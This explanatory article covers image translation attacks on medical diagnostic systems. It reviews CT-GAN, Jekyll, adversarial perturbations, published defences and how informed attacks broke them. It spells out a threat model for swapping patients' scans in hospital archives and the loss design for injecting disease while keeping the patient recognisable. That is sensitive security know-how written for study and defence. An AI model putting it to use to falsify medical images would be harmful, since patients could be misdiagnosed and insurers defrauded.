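# Image Translation Attacks on Medical Diagnostic Systems

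## What is an image translation attack on a diagnostic system?

An image translation attack is the malicious use of a generative model to change what a patient's medical image appears to show. For example, the model can take a chest X-ray of someone with a healthy heart and return one in which the heart is enlarged but the ribs and lungs still look like that patient's. If the altered image replaces the original in the hospital's records, a doctor may diagnose heart disease in a healthy person. A diagnostic classifier, which is a model that detects whether a medical image shows a disease, may make the same mistake. Adding signs of a disease is called disease injection. The same methods can also erase signs of a disease the patient has, which is called disease removal.

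Two early demonstrations come up repeatedly in work on these attacks. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) added lung cancer to some CT scans and removed it from others. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) translated whole chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

### One X-ray, from scanner to diagnosis

When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, a clinician may order a chest X-ray and schedule it through the radiology information system. A technologist takes the image, checks it, may add a note, and sends it to the picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as the usual sequence. A PACS is a network built around a central server that receives scans from the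 imaging machines, stores them, and delivers them to doctors on request. The images are sent in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format, an international standard that dates from 1993 and that almost every radiology device now supports.

In a hospital that uses a diagnostic classifier, the X-ray goes to both the classifier and a doctor. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* (Tsai, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at National Taiwan University Hospital. The system automatically fetches chest X-rays from the PACS, processes them in about a minute, and texts clinicians about abnormal findings. The doctor opens the same image at a viewing workstation.

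Mirsky and colleagues place the tampering after the scan and before the diagnosis, while the file is in storage or moving across the network. Both readers, the doctor and the software, then work from the altered copy. The attacker has little time, though. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) reports a median of four minutes from X-ray to software report in a Turkish emergency department. If the swap came after the software report, the doctor would see an enlarged heart next to a report based on the original image of a healthy one, and the mismatch might reveal the attack.

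Cawthra and colleagues list unauthorised changes to stored images among the threats to a PACS and warn that clinicians may not notice the changes. They rate the likelihood of such changes as moderate without safeguards, and the risk of a resulting misdiagnosis as high. These ratings are expert judgements from an assessment of a laboratory that imitates a hospital's imaging network, rather than counts of incidents.

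### What the classifier reports

A diagnostic classifier typically scores each finding on its list, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. hChestXR, the commercial product in Damar and Yaman's study, scores eight findings from 1 to 100, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It treats a score above 50 as positive and marks the finding's location on the image. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the tool studied in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, scores ten findings from 0 to 100 and adds a heatmap.

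The software's list of findings limits how an attack can affect it. Lunit's list includes cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but hChestXR's does not, so an attacker who injected cardiomegaly into an image read by hChestXR would have to rely on the doctor to see it.

The cut-off also matters, because it can vary widely. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested different cut-offs on a year of routine chest X-rays from a university hospital. For pleural effusion, scored from 0 to 1, it compared the developer's cut-off of 0.145 with one of 0.033. In a sample of 200 inpatient X-rays, the lower cut-off raised the share of effusions the software caught from 76% to 94%. Across all inpatient X-rays, it raised the share flagged from 41% to 59%. An attacker who doesn't know the cut-off can't aim for a score just past it. Injected signs of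 disease have to be obvious enough to score above a high cut-off, and real signs have to be removed thoroughly enough that any traces score below a low one.

### GANs and image translation

Both CT-GAN and Jekyll use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which receives a mixture of generated and real images and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two better, and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. After many rounds, the generated images closely resemble the real ones, and the developer can then discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

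A plain GAN's generator starts from random numbers, and different numbers yield different chest X-rays. Mangaokar and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out which numbers govern the disease and which govern the anatomy. That makes a plain GAN a poor tool for changing a particular person's X-ray, since it would produce a convincing image that doesn't match any real person.

In image translation, the generator starts from a picture. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) defines it as converting one representation of a scene into another, such as a greyscale photograph into a colour one. The paper's model, CycleGAN, turned horses into zebras in photos and summer views of Yosemite into winter ones.

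Image translation also has ordinary medical uses. Liang, Huang and Antani (2022), in *Image Translation by Ad CycleGAN for COVID-19 X-Ray Images*, describe conversion between MRI and CT as the most common. It can give doctors a second kind of image without a second examination, and can reduce the patient's exposure to radiation. They translated normal chest X-rays into COVID-19 ones because classifiers need many examples of a disease to learn from, and few were available early in the pandemic. This is technically disease injection, but it isn't an attack because the images go into a training set rather than a patient's record.

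A translation model can learn from paired or unpaired data. In paired training, the developer supplies the right answer for every input. For disease injection, that would mean X-rays of the same patient with and without the disease. Mangaokar and colleagues note that such pairs are usually not public and would be hard for an attacker to collect. Unpaired training needs only X-rays of two different groups of people, one with the disease and one without, and public research datasets include both. Mangaokar and colleagues used a chest X-ray dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, which has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, with anonymous patient numbers and labels for 14 diseases.

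With unpaired data, nothing ties an output to its input. The generator could turn one patient's healthy chest X-ray into a diseased one with someone else's ribs, and the discriminator would not penalize the mismatch, because it checks only whether the result looks like a real diseased X-ray. Zhu and colleagues observe that infinitely many mappings would produce an equally realistic collection. They address this with cycle consistency, which requires that an image translated to the other kind and back return nearly unchanged. They compare this to translating an English sentence into French and back, which should produce the original sentence. A model that discards the patient's anatomy in the first translation will struggle to restore it in the second. Jekyll builds on this idea and adds training terms for disease and identity.

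An attacker can sometimes use paired methods. Mirsky and colleagues used one on CT scans for inpainting, which means regenerating one region of an image so that it fits its surroundings. The developer blanks out a region of an existing scan and uses the original as the correct output, so every scan supplies its own pair. They also tried CycleGAN and found that it could not inject realistic cancer into three-dimensional scans, perhaps because the anatomy was too complex and there were too few training scans. An attacker therefore needs unpaired data to translate a whole image, but not to fill in a small region.

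### What the attacker has, and what the attacker wants

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and knows. In the one that Mangaokar and colleagues set out, a patient visits an imaging lab, and the attacker obtains the resulting image, translates it to show a disease, and puts the translated version in its place. The attacker then removes the original, so that nobody else sees it. They make four assumptions:

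1. The attacker can read the victim's image and replace it.
2. The attacker can train on public datasets that carry disease labels and anonymous patient numbers. Nobody needs to have outlined the diseased areas by hand.
3. The attacker has a single image of the victim and no earlier ones.
4. The attacker does not know whether a doctor, a classifier or both will examine the image, and cannot submit test images to the classifier.

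The last three require very little of the attacker. The fourth distinguishes the attack from methods that tune an image against a specific classifier, because the translated X-ray contains visible signs of the disease and so should work on any competent reader.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because the attacker must also get rid of the original image. A copy that the patient took home on a disc would be enough to expose the swap. Mangaokar and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to known weaknesses in hospital networks, but some attackers may already have access. One they suggest is a dishonest clinic that wants an insurer to pay for unnecessary procedures, and a clinic that takes its own X-rays would not need to break into a network.

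The first of the attacker's three goals is to change the diagnosis to one of their choosing. Jekyll mainly injects disease into images, but the method can also make diseased images look healthy.

The second goal is identity preservation, which means keeping the anatomy that marks an image as a particular patient's. Chest X-rays and retinal photographs contain patterns distinctive of each patient, and a doctor or an identity-checking program can compare a new image with the patient's older ones. That comparison could expose the simpler fraud of filing another patient's diseased X-ray under the victim's name. The hospital may hold the older images, but under the third assumption the attacker has never seen them.

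Finally, the altered images have to stay plausible at later visits, because a disease that disappeared or advanced suddenly between appointments would raise suspicion. Mangaokar and colleagues use the example of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that their dataset grades as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. A convincing series of altered photographs would move through those grades in order. The attacker would also need access to the patient's images at each visit, so this third goal makes the first assumption harder to meet.

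### Perturbed, altered and synthetic images

Much of the literature uses "medical deepfake" for any of these products and for several others. General definitions of "deepfake" are already broad. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) applies the term to media that are either synthetic or heavily manipulated, and describes the boundary with other manipulated media as increasingly blurred. For medical images, it helps to distinguish three cases.

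A perturbed image is a real patient's image with an adversarial perturbation added. The perturbation is a change, too small to see, that is computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A radiologist looking at a perturbed X-ray of a healthy chest still sees a healthy chest.

An altered image is a real patient's image that someone has changed by any method. This includes perturbed images, but the alterations that matter for a translation attack are ones a doctor can see, such as an added or removed tumour. A translated X-ray is an altered image even though the generator redraws the entire picture, because the generator works from a real patient's scan and its output still shows that patient's anatomy.

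A synthetic image is generated without starting from a real patient's scan. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "medical deepfakes" mainly in this sense. Half of its 116,000 images are real and half come from generative models. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that such collections miss the likelier threat of targeted tampering with authentic scans. Its own collection has 30,000 real images, 30,000 healthy scans with an added lesion and 30,000 diseased scans with the lesion removed.

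Whether a fake is synthetic or altered affects what a result means. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists, once they knew that fakes were present, told real X-rays from ChatGPT-generated ones with 75% accuracy on average. Those fakes were synthetic and showed no real person, so the radiologists had no earlier X-rays to compare them with. The figure therefore can't be applied to altered images. The study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, also warned that hackers could insert synthetic images into hospital records to manipulate diagnoses. They could, but a synthetic X-ray filed under a real patient's name, like a stranger's X-ray, would not match the patient's earlier images.

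## How does it differ from adding invisible noise, and would a more robust classifier stop it?

An attacker who only needs to fool the software can add invisible noise, called an adversarial perturbation, to the image. This can make a diagnostic classifier report an enlarged heart on an X-ray that still shows a normal one. Developers can train classifiers to resist such perturbations, a property called robustness. Robustness does much less against a translation attack, because that attack changes the anatomy visible in the image.

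### How a perturbation works

Write the original image as a list of pixel values $x$, and the perturbation as a list of changes $d$. The perturbed image is

$$x' = x + d, \qquad |d_i| \le e \ \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

where $e$ is a bound small enough to keep the change hard to see. The attacker also needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Training already supplies one, called the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the wrong answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define the attack as a search for the $d$ within the bound that makes the loss as high as possible.

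A toy classifier shows how tiny changes can alter a diagnosis. Suppose an X-ray has 50,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and reports disease if the total is above 0. Half the weights are +0.001 and half are −0.001, and a certain healthy X-ray scores −0.1. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.004, about one step on the 256-level grey scale of an ordinary image file. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one adds 0.001 × 0.004 = 0.000004 per pixel. Over 50,000 pixels that comes to 0.2, so the score rises to +0.1 and the classifier reports disease. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.001.

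A deep neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so an attacker with access to its internals can instead use its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction the gradient indicates. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the bound. Attacks that use the classifier's own gradient are called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker usually trains a substitute classifier, computes the perturbation on that, and hopes it also fools the real target.

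### What perturbations did to medical classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built classifiers for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Their accuracies on clean images were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%. White-box PGD attacks reduced all three accuracies to 0%, and the classifiers gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. Black-box attacks, computed on a separately trained network of the same design, reduced them to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%. The group also published its warning in *Science* as *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019).

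Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran white-box attacks on the same three tasks. With a bound of 1/255, the three strongest methods cut accuracy from between 87% and 94% to below 0.5%. They report that attacks on everyday photographs often need a bound above 8/255, but the comparison is loose because that figure comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label out of many. They mainly attribute the vulnerability to developers using networks built for large collections of varied photographs on much simpler medical tasks. In their account, the oversized network's loss rises steeply around each image, so a small change to the image increases the loss sharply.

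In practice, an attacker may not have the target classifier and may instead design the perturbation on a substitute. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied what makes such a perturbation also work on the target. The biggest factor was pre-training, the common practice of starting with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In one test, the target was trained on a small set of retinal photographs and the substitute on a larger set with no images in common. When both were pre-trained and shared a design, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. When their designs differed, it fell to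 0.45. Without pre-training, the attack had almost no effect, but the classifier was already poor, with an AUC of 0.61.

X-rays were harder to attack this way. In the same test, the AUC of the pre-trained X-ray classifiers fell only from 0.69 to 0.58. At the perturbation bound they chose, Bortsova and colleagues could see a subtle change in X-rays when they put the original and perturbed images side by side, but hardly any in retinal photographs. They advise developers not to rely only on standard pre-trained networks and public data, though they concede that following this advice may reduce accuracy.

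### Why a doctor spoils the attack

Mangaokar and colleagues argue that adding invisible noise to an X-ray fails wherever a person also checks the image, because the altered X-ray still looks healthy to a radiologist. They chose image translation instead.

That is convincing for clear-cut images but less so for borderline ones. Finlayson and colleagues point out that specialists often disagree about what a medical image shows. If an attacker perturbs only ambiguous images, a doctor who disagrees with the software can't easily tell that anyone has interfered.

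The argument also assumes that a doctor is involved. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of software that can make a diagnosis from images without a clinician. The software diagnoses diabetic eye disease. Finlayson and colleagues imagine further uses in which nobody checks the picture. An insurer might require a classifier's confirmation before paying for skin surgery, and a dishonest dermatologist could then perturb the photographs. A regulator might let software measure tumours in a drug trial, which would tempt the company running the trial to perturb the images. An insurer could also perturb mildly positive retinal photographs to avoid paying for operations.

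These were hypothetical cases, and the approval shows only that one regulator permits software to diagnose alone. It is unclear what share of scans software reads without a doctor in 2026. Partial automation poses a weaker version of the same problem. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, note that a wrong software result can change which patients a radiologist sees first, or where on the image the radiologist looks. A perturbation that made the software miss a collapsed lung could delay treatment without deceiving the doctor.

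### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer computes a damaging perturbation against the classifier as it currently stands, then trains the classifier to give the original, correct label anyway. Dong and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|d_i|\le e} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part represents the attacker, who picks the worst $d$ for an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part represents the developer, who adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to keep the average loss $L$ low under those worst choices of $d$.

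In the toy example, the attacker raised the score by the bound times the combined size of the weights, or 0.004 × 50 = 0.2. Adversarial training would shrink weights that contribute little to a correct diagnosis. If the combined size fell to 20 and the healthy X-ray still scored −0.1, the attacker could raise the score by only 0.08, to −0.02, and the classifier would still report a healthy chest.

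Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) tested this on three kinds of cancer imaging in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*. Before any attack, accuracy was 75.4% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 93.6% on MRI. The worst attacks reduced it to 25.6%, 23.5% and 6.3%, respectively. Adversarial training then raised accuracy on perturbed images by up to 42.9 percentage points for CT, 35.7 for mammograms and 73.2 for MRI. Those gains are best cases, and the training helped less against stronger attacks.

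The kind of attack used in training matters as well. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), which examined classifiers for tissue slides, found that robust training required precise knowledge of the attack the classifier would face. Changing the network design helped more than robust training. Vision transformers, a newer design, matched the older convolutional networks on clean slides and were orders of magnitude more robust to attacks.

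### Attackers who know the defence

"Soon after a defense method is published, someone will break it," Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis at Radboud University, told Communications of the ACM in 2019. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested this claim on five published defences in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. The designers had evaluated their defences against attackers who ignored them, but Levy and colleagues designed perturbations that took the defences into account and stayed within the designers' size limits.

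| Defence | Images | Accuracy on clean images | Under the designers' attack | Under an informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that monitors the classifier's internal activity | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several classifiers averaged, with adversarial training | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist perturbation | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
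| Detector combined with adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Detector combined with adversarial training | Retinal scan | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

Ma and colleagues found that perturbations disturb a medical classifier's internal activity so widely that simple detectors could pick them out with an AUC above 0.98. But the attackers in that study weren't trying to avoid detection, and a detector built on much the same idea was almost useless against an attacker who was.

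Levy and colleagues used different networks in two of the defences, the averaged classifiers and the extra layers, because the originals performed poorly on their data, so those two results are less direct tests of the published systems. Still, no defence in the table kept its accuracy above 23%.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

More recent work shows that careful adversarial training can hold up better than this. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained classifiers on five medical datasets and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Under attack, the ordinary classifiers got at most 0.04% of the images right, while the adversarially trained ones got between 57% and 74% right. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. The images were only 32 pixels on a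 side, far smaller than the images hospitals use for diagnosis, so the figures may not carry over to full-size scans.

Mouton and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain the lost accuracy. They perturbed each training image until a classifier reported a randomly chosen label, then gave the image that label. To a radiologist, these would be ordinary-looking images with nonsensical labels. Yet a new classifier trained only on them scored 82% on unperturbed pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. Medical images evidently contain patterns that predict disease but that people can't recognise, and a perturbation can easily flip these patterns. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using them, which makes it more robust but somewhat less accurate.

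Hospitals may also adopt vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *SafeMed-R1* on about 89,000 image-question pairs from eight kinds of medical imaging. Two versions trained on ordinary medical images answered about 95% of questions correctly, but only about 25% once PGD had perturbed the images. Adversarial training raised the better of the two to 84% under attack, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 91%. General-purpose models with no medical training started lower but fell less, with one dropping from 78% to 59.5%, so the specialised training had apparently improved accuracy by relying on patterns that were easy to disrupt. Pramana and colleagues did not try attacks tailored to the model's reasoning, the sort of test that defeated the defences in Levy and colleagues' study.

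Medical vision-language models have another weakness that ordinary classifiers lack. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that most of them get substantially worse when someone adds misleading information to the input. Training against misleading cues helped, including on kinds of image that the training hadn't covered. However, a model that resists misleading cues may not resist pixel noise, or vice versa, because they are different problems.

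### Why robustness can't stop a good translation

All the perturbation defences above deal with changes that leave the diagnosis intact. Translation changes the signs of disease themselves, a distinction that Bortsova and colleagues also draw, and this leads to an argument that robustness is the wrong remedy for it:

1. Robust training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when an image changes slightly and the diagnosis stays the same.
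2. A good translation makes a large change, and the result shows real signs of the disease.
3. A classifier that reports the disease has therefore read the pixels correctly. What is false is the claim that the image shows this patient's body.
4. So a more robust classifier would make the same report.

It is worth checking how large "large" is. Pramana and colleagues describe a technique called randomized smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. The model answers many times with random noise added to the image, and the most common answer wins. No perturbation smaller than a radius $R$ can then change that answer, where

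$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two most common answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and a 90–10 split between answers, $R$ is about 0.32. Now suppose that enlarging a heart on an X-ray brightens 2,000 pixels of dark lung by 0.3 each. The size of that change is about 13.4, some forty times the guaranteed radius. (Even the toy perturbation from earlier, at about 0.9, falls outside it.)

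A better method might widen the radius, but a radius wide enough to stop the translation attack would also keep the classifier from detecting real heart disease. The classifier would have to ignore the difference between a patient's healthy X-ray and the X-ray the same patient would have with a truly enlarged heart. It would give both the same answer, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Developers could instead add translated X-rays to the training set with the label "healthy", but the effect would depend on whether the generator leaves traces. If it does, the classifier might learn to recognise them. It would then be working as a detector of altered images, which is a separate defence with its own weaknesses. If there are no traces, the label contradicts what the image shows, and the classifier learns to discount real signs of disease. Liang and colleagues did the opposite, making translated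 COVID-19 X-rays to serve as training examples of the disease.

Adversarial training may even make a classifier more likely to change its diagnosis to match a good translation. Mouton and colleagues found that it shifts the classifier towards features that people can recognise, which are the features a translation changes. They did not test translated images, so the effect on translation attacks is an inference from how the training works.

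The same logic applies to removing disease. If a translation has erased every sign of a tumour, "no tumour" is the right answer for that image. If faint traces remain, a more sensitive classifier might catch them, but that sensitivity is different from robustness to noise.

In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues considered perturbations a likelier threat than translation, because translated images were hard to control and to make realistic, whereas noise within a small bound always leaves the image looking real. This is a fair point about how often the second premise holds, which depends on how well translated images convince doctors. The conclusion still holds when a translation does convince them.

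### When the classifier is fooled and the doctor isn't

A poor translation, by contrast, might contain patterns that a classifier associates with a disease but show nothing that a doctor would recognize as disease. The pneumonia experiment by Mouton and colleagues shows that such patterns exist. A GAN's generator could plausibly learn them, since it is trained against another neural network, the discriminator. In that case the classifier has misclassified the image, and robust training is worth trying.

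Pal and colleagues used a diffusion model, which edits an image by removing noise step by step, to redraw chest X-rays so that a classifier would get them wrong while the anatomy stayed the same. On one classifier for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), AUC dropped from 0.79 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images, but for only 73.8% when the classifiers had to report many diseases at once. Redrawing changed the clinician's reading of the other 26.2%, so those images were closer to translations and the classifier's new answer may have been partly right. This was an initial assessment, and Pal and colleagues say it needs repeating with several radiologists.

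They also tried defences on one of the multi-disease classifiers, whose AUC had fallen from 0.80 to 0.44. Blurring or compressing the images before classification raised it only to about 0.46. Adversarial training on mostly attacked images raised it to 0.54. So even against images that the classifier really had misread, the best defence recovered about a quarter of the loss.

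## How does a translation model add a disease and keep the patient recognisable?

To mislead a doctor, a translation model has to add convincing signs of a disease without changing the rest of the patient's anatomy. These aims conflict because the patient is most recognisable when the image is left unchanged, while the surest way to show the disease is to return an X-ray of someone else who has it. Mangaokar and colleagues built Jekyll on CycleGAN and balanced the two aims by training it on a combination of four scores for its translations.

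### Two generators and two discriminators

Jekyll has two generators and two discriminators. The generator $G$ turns an image from the healthy set $X$ into a diseased one, and $F$ turns an image from the diseased set $Y$ into a healthy one. The discriminator $D_Y$ scores how much an image looks like a real diseased image, and $D_X$ does the same for healthy images.

After training, an attacker needs only $G$ to add a disease, and a single pass through it produces the altered image. $F$ is needed during training because cycle consistency requires translating images back. If the two collections swap roles, the same design removes a disease.

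Training also uses two networks that exist before the generators start to learn, a disease classifier and a patient-recognition network. Each of the four scores is called a loss, and a lower loss is better.

### The adversarial loss

The adversarial loss measures whether a translated image passes for a real image of the target kind. In CycleGAN's usual version, which Zhu and colleagues preferred because it made training more stable and improved the images, the discriminator should give real images a score of 1 and generated ones a score of 0. For diseased images, training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

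$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(D_Y(y)-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_Y(G(x))^2\big]$$

and adjusts the generator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(D_Y(G(x))-1)^2\big].$$

$x$ is a real healthy image, $y$ is a real diseased one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such images. This version is called least squares because it squares the errors. If the discriminator gives a translated X-ray a score of 0.7, the generator's loss on it is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

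Mangaokar and colleagues write a single formula for both networks:

$$L_{GAN}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[D_Y(y)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(D_Y(G(x))-1)^2\big].$$

The discriminators maximise this formula, while the generators minimise it. If scores stay between 0 and 1, a discriminator reaches the maximum by giving real images 1 and translated images 0, as in the usual version. The labels look reversed because the formula is smallest when real images score 0 and translated ones score 1. The generator can affect only the second term, which is the same as its usual loss. The only difference is that this version needs limits on the scores, whereas the usual version has a fixed target for each score. Without limits, the discriminator could increase the total forever by giving real images larger and larger scores.

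A matching formula covers $F$ and $D_X$, and the full adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is the sum of the two.

This loss does not tie an output to its input, as the example of the healthy X-ray with a stranger's ribs showed. Zhu and colleagues also found it hard to train with this loss alone. The generator often collapsed, producing the same output for every input.

### The disease loss

In theory the adversarial loss should be enough to add a disease, since a healthy image shouldn't pass for a diseased one. Mangaokar and colleagues found that in practice it wasn't. The signs of a disease can be as subtle as a small change in the shape of the heart, so a generator can get a good adversarial score by more or less copying its input. They therefore added a loss based on the disease classifier, $S$:

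$$L_{disease}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log S(G(x))\big],$$

where $S(G(x))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target disease. This is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of a classifier's error, with the target disease as the correct answer. A translated image that the classifier considers 95% likely to show the disease has a loss of 0.05. At 80% the loss is 0.22, and at 10% it is 2.30.

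Other researchers have added classifiers to CycleGAN for harmless reasons. When Liang and colleagues translated normal X-rays into COVID-19 ones, plain CycleGAN produced plausible images that a separate classifier did not reliably put in the right category. Adding a pre-trained classifier to the training improved the accuracy. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) used the idea to explain a pneumonia classifier to people without medical training, by showing how an X-ray would have to change for the classifier to reach the opposite decision. They point out that plain CycleGAN can't do this reliably, because it learns how two collections of images differ without taking the classifier's decisions into account.

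GANterfactual trains its translation model using the classifier that people want to understand. Jekyll's attacker cannot access the hospital's classifier, so they train a stand-in on public data.

### The cycle and identity losses

The cycle loss compares each image with what comes back after a round trip:

$$L_{cycle}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big].$$

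The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. The first term covers translation from healthy to diseased and back, and the second covers translation from diseased to healthy and back.

Mangaokar and colleagues argue that this does not always preserve identity, because the formula never defines what makes an image a particular patient's. A pixel of rib counts the same as a pixel of empty background. They add an identity loss, which compares images through the patient-recognition network:

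$$L_{identity}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert h(x)-h(G(x))\rVert_1+\lVert h(F(G(x)))-h(G(x))\rVert_1\big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers, called features, that an inner layer of the network computes from image $x$. The first part compares the original with the translation, and the second compares the translation with the image after the round trip. (Liang and colleagues use "identity loss" for something else, a check that an image already of the target kind passes through the generator unchanged.)

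The attacker has only one image of the victim, which is too little to train a network to identify them. The attacker can instead use features from the inner layer of a network trained to tell thousands of other patients apart. That network has learned which details vary from person to person, and its features measure those details even in someone who wasn't in its training data.

Chest X-rays are well suited to this because they contain many features that identify the patient. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026), a paper on privacy in medical imaging, lists bone structure, body build and the outline of the heart among them. It cites a network by Packhäuser and colleagues that judged whether two X-rays belonged to the same patient with an AUC of 0.994, using the same public dataset that Jekyll's X-rays came from. Injecting cardiomegaly changes the heart's outline, so some loss of identity is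 unavoidable, and training can only keep it small.

In other kinds of image, the identifying details are fainter. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, studied optical coherence tomography, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. They edited scans of patients with age-related macular degeneration using three diffusion-based methods, none of which had a loss for identity. All three produced realistic scans and made the intended changes about equally well, but they differed in how well they preserved the patient's identity. Four clinically trained readers judged whether pairs of scans showed the same eye. For one method, tuned only for realism and successful editing, the readers judged the edited scan to be of a different eye more often than of the same one. For the other two, they recognised the eye about as well as they did in pairs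 of real scans.

Posada and colleagues also explain that counting changed pixels is a poor test of whether a scan still looks like the same patient's, because a tiny change to certain blood vessels can make it look like someone else's, while a large change caused by disease may leave it recognisable. CT-GAN's inpainting avoids much of this difficulty because it regenerates only a small region.

### Combining the losses

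Jekyll's total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L=w_1L_{adv}+w_2L_{disease}+w_3L_{identity}+w_4L_{cycle}.$$

Each weight $w$ sets how much its loss counts. An invented example with equal weights of 1 shows how the sum works. Suppose the generator could return one of three images for a victim with a healthy heart:

| Output | Adversarial | Disease | Identity | Cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy of the input | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.35 |
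| Another patient's diseased image | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| The victim's image with an enlarged heart | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The copy preserves the patient perfectly but shows no disease. The other patient's image is a real diseased X-ray, so it does best on the first two losses, but it shows the wrong person. The victim's image with an enlarged heart has the lowest total loss, although it isn't the best on any single loss.

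Without the disease loss, the copy has the lowest total loss at 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the image with the enlarged heart and 1.50 for the other patient's image. Without the identity and cycle losses, the other patient's image has the lowest total at 0.05, compared with 0.32 for the enlarged heart. If only the identity loss is missing, the enlarged heart still has the lowest total at 0.42, compared with 0.65 for the other patient's image, because the cycle loss also penalises that image. When Mangaokar and colleagues removed losses from Jekyll itself, disease injection became less successful without the disease loss, and identity preservation became somewhat worse without the identity loss.

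The weights matter too. If the other three stay at 1, the enlarged heart wins only while the weight on the disease loss is between about 0.14 and 6.8. Below that range the copy wins, and above it the stranger does. (Real training adjusts the generator gradually over many images instead of choosing from a list, but it faces the same trade-off.)

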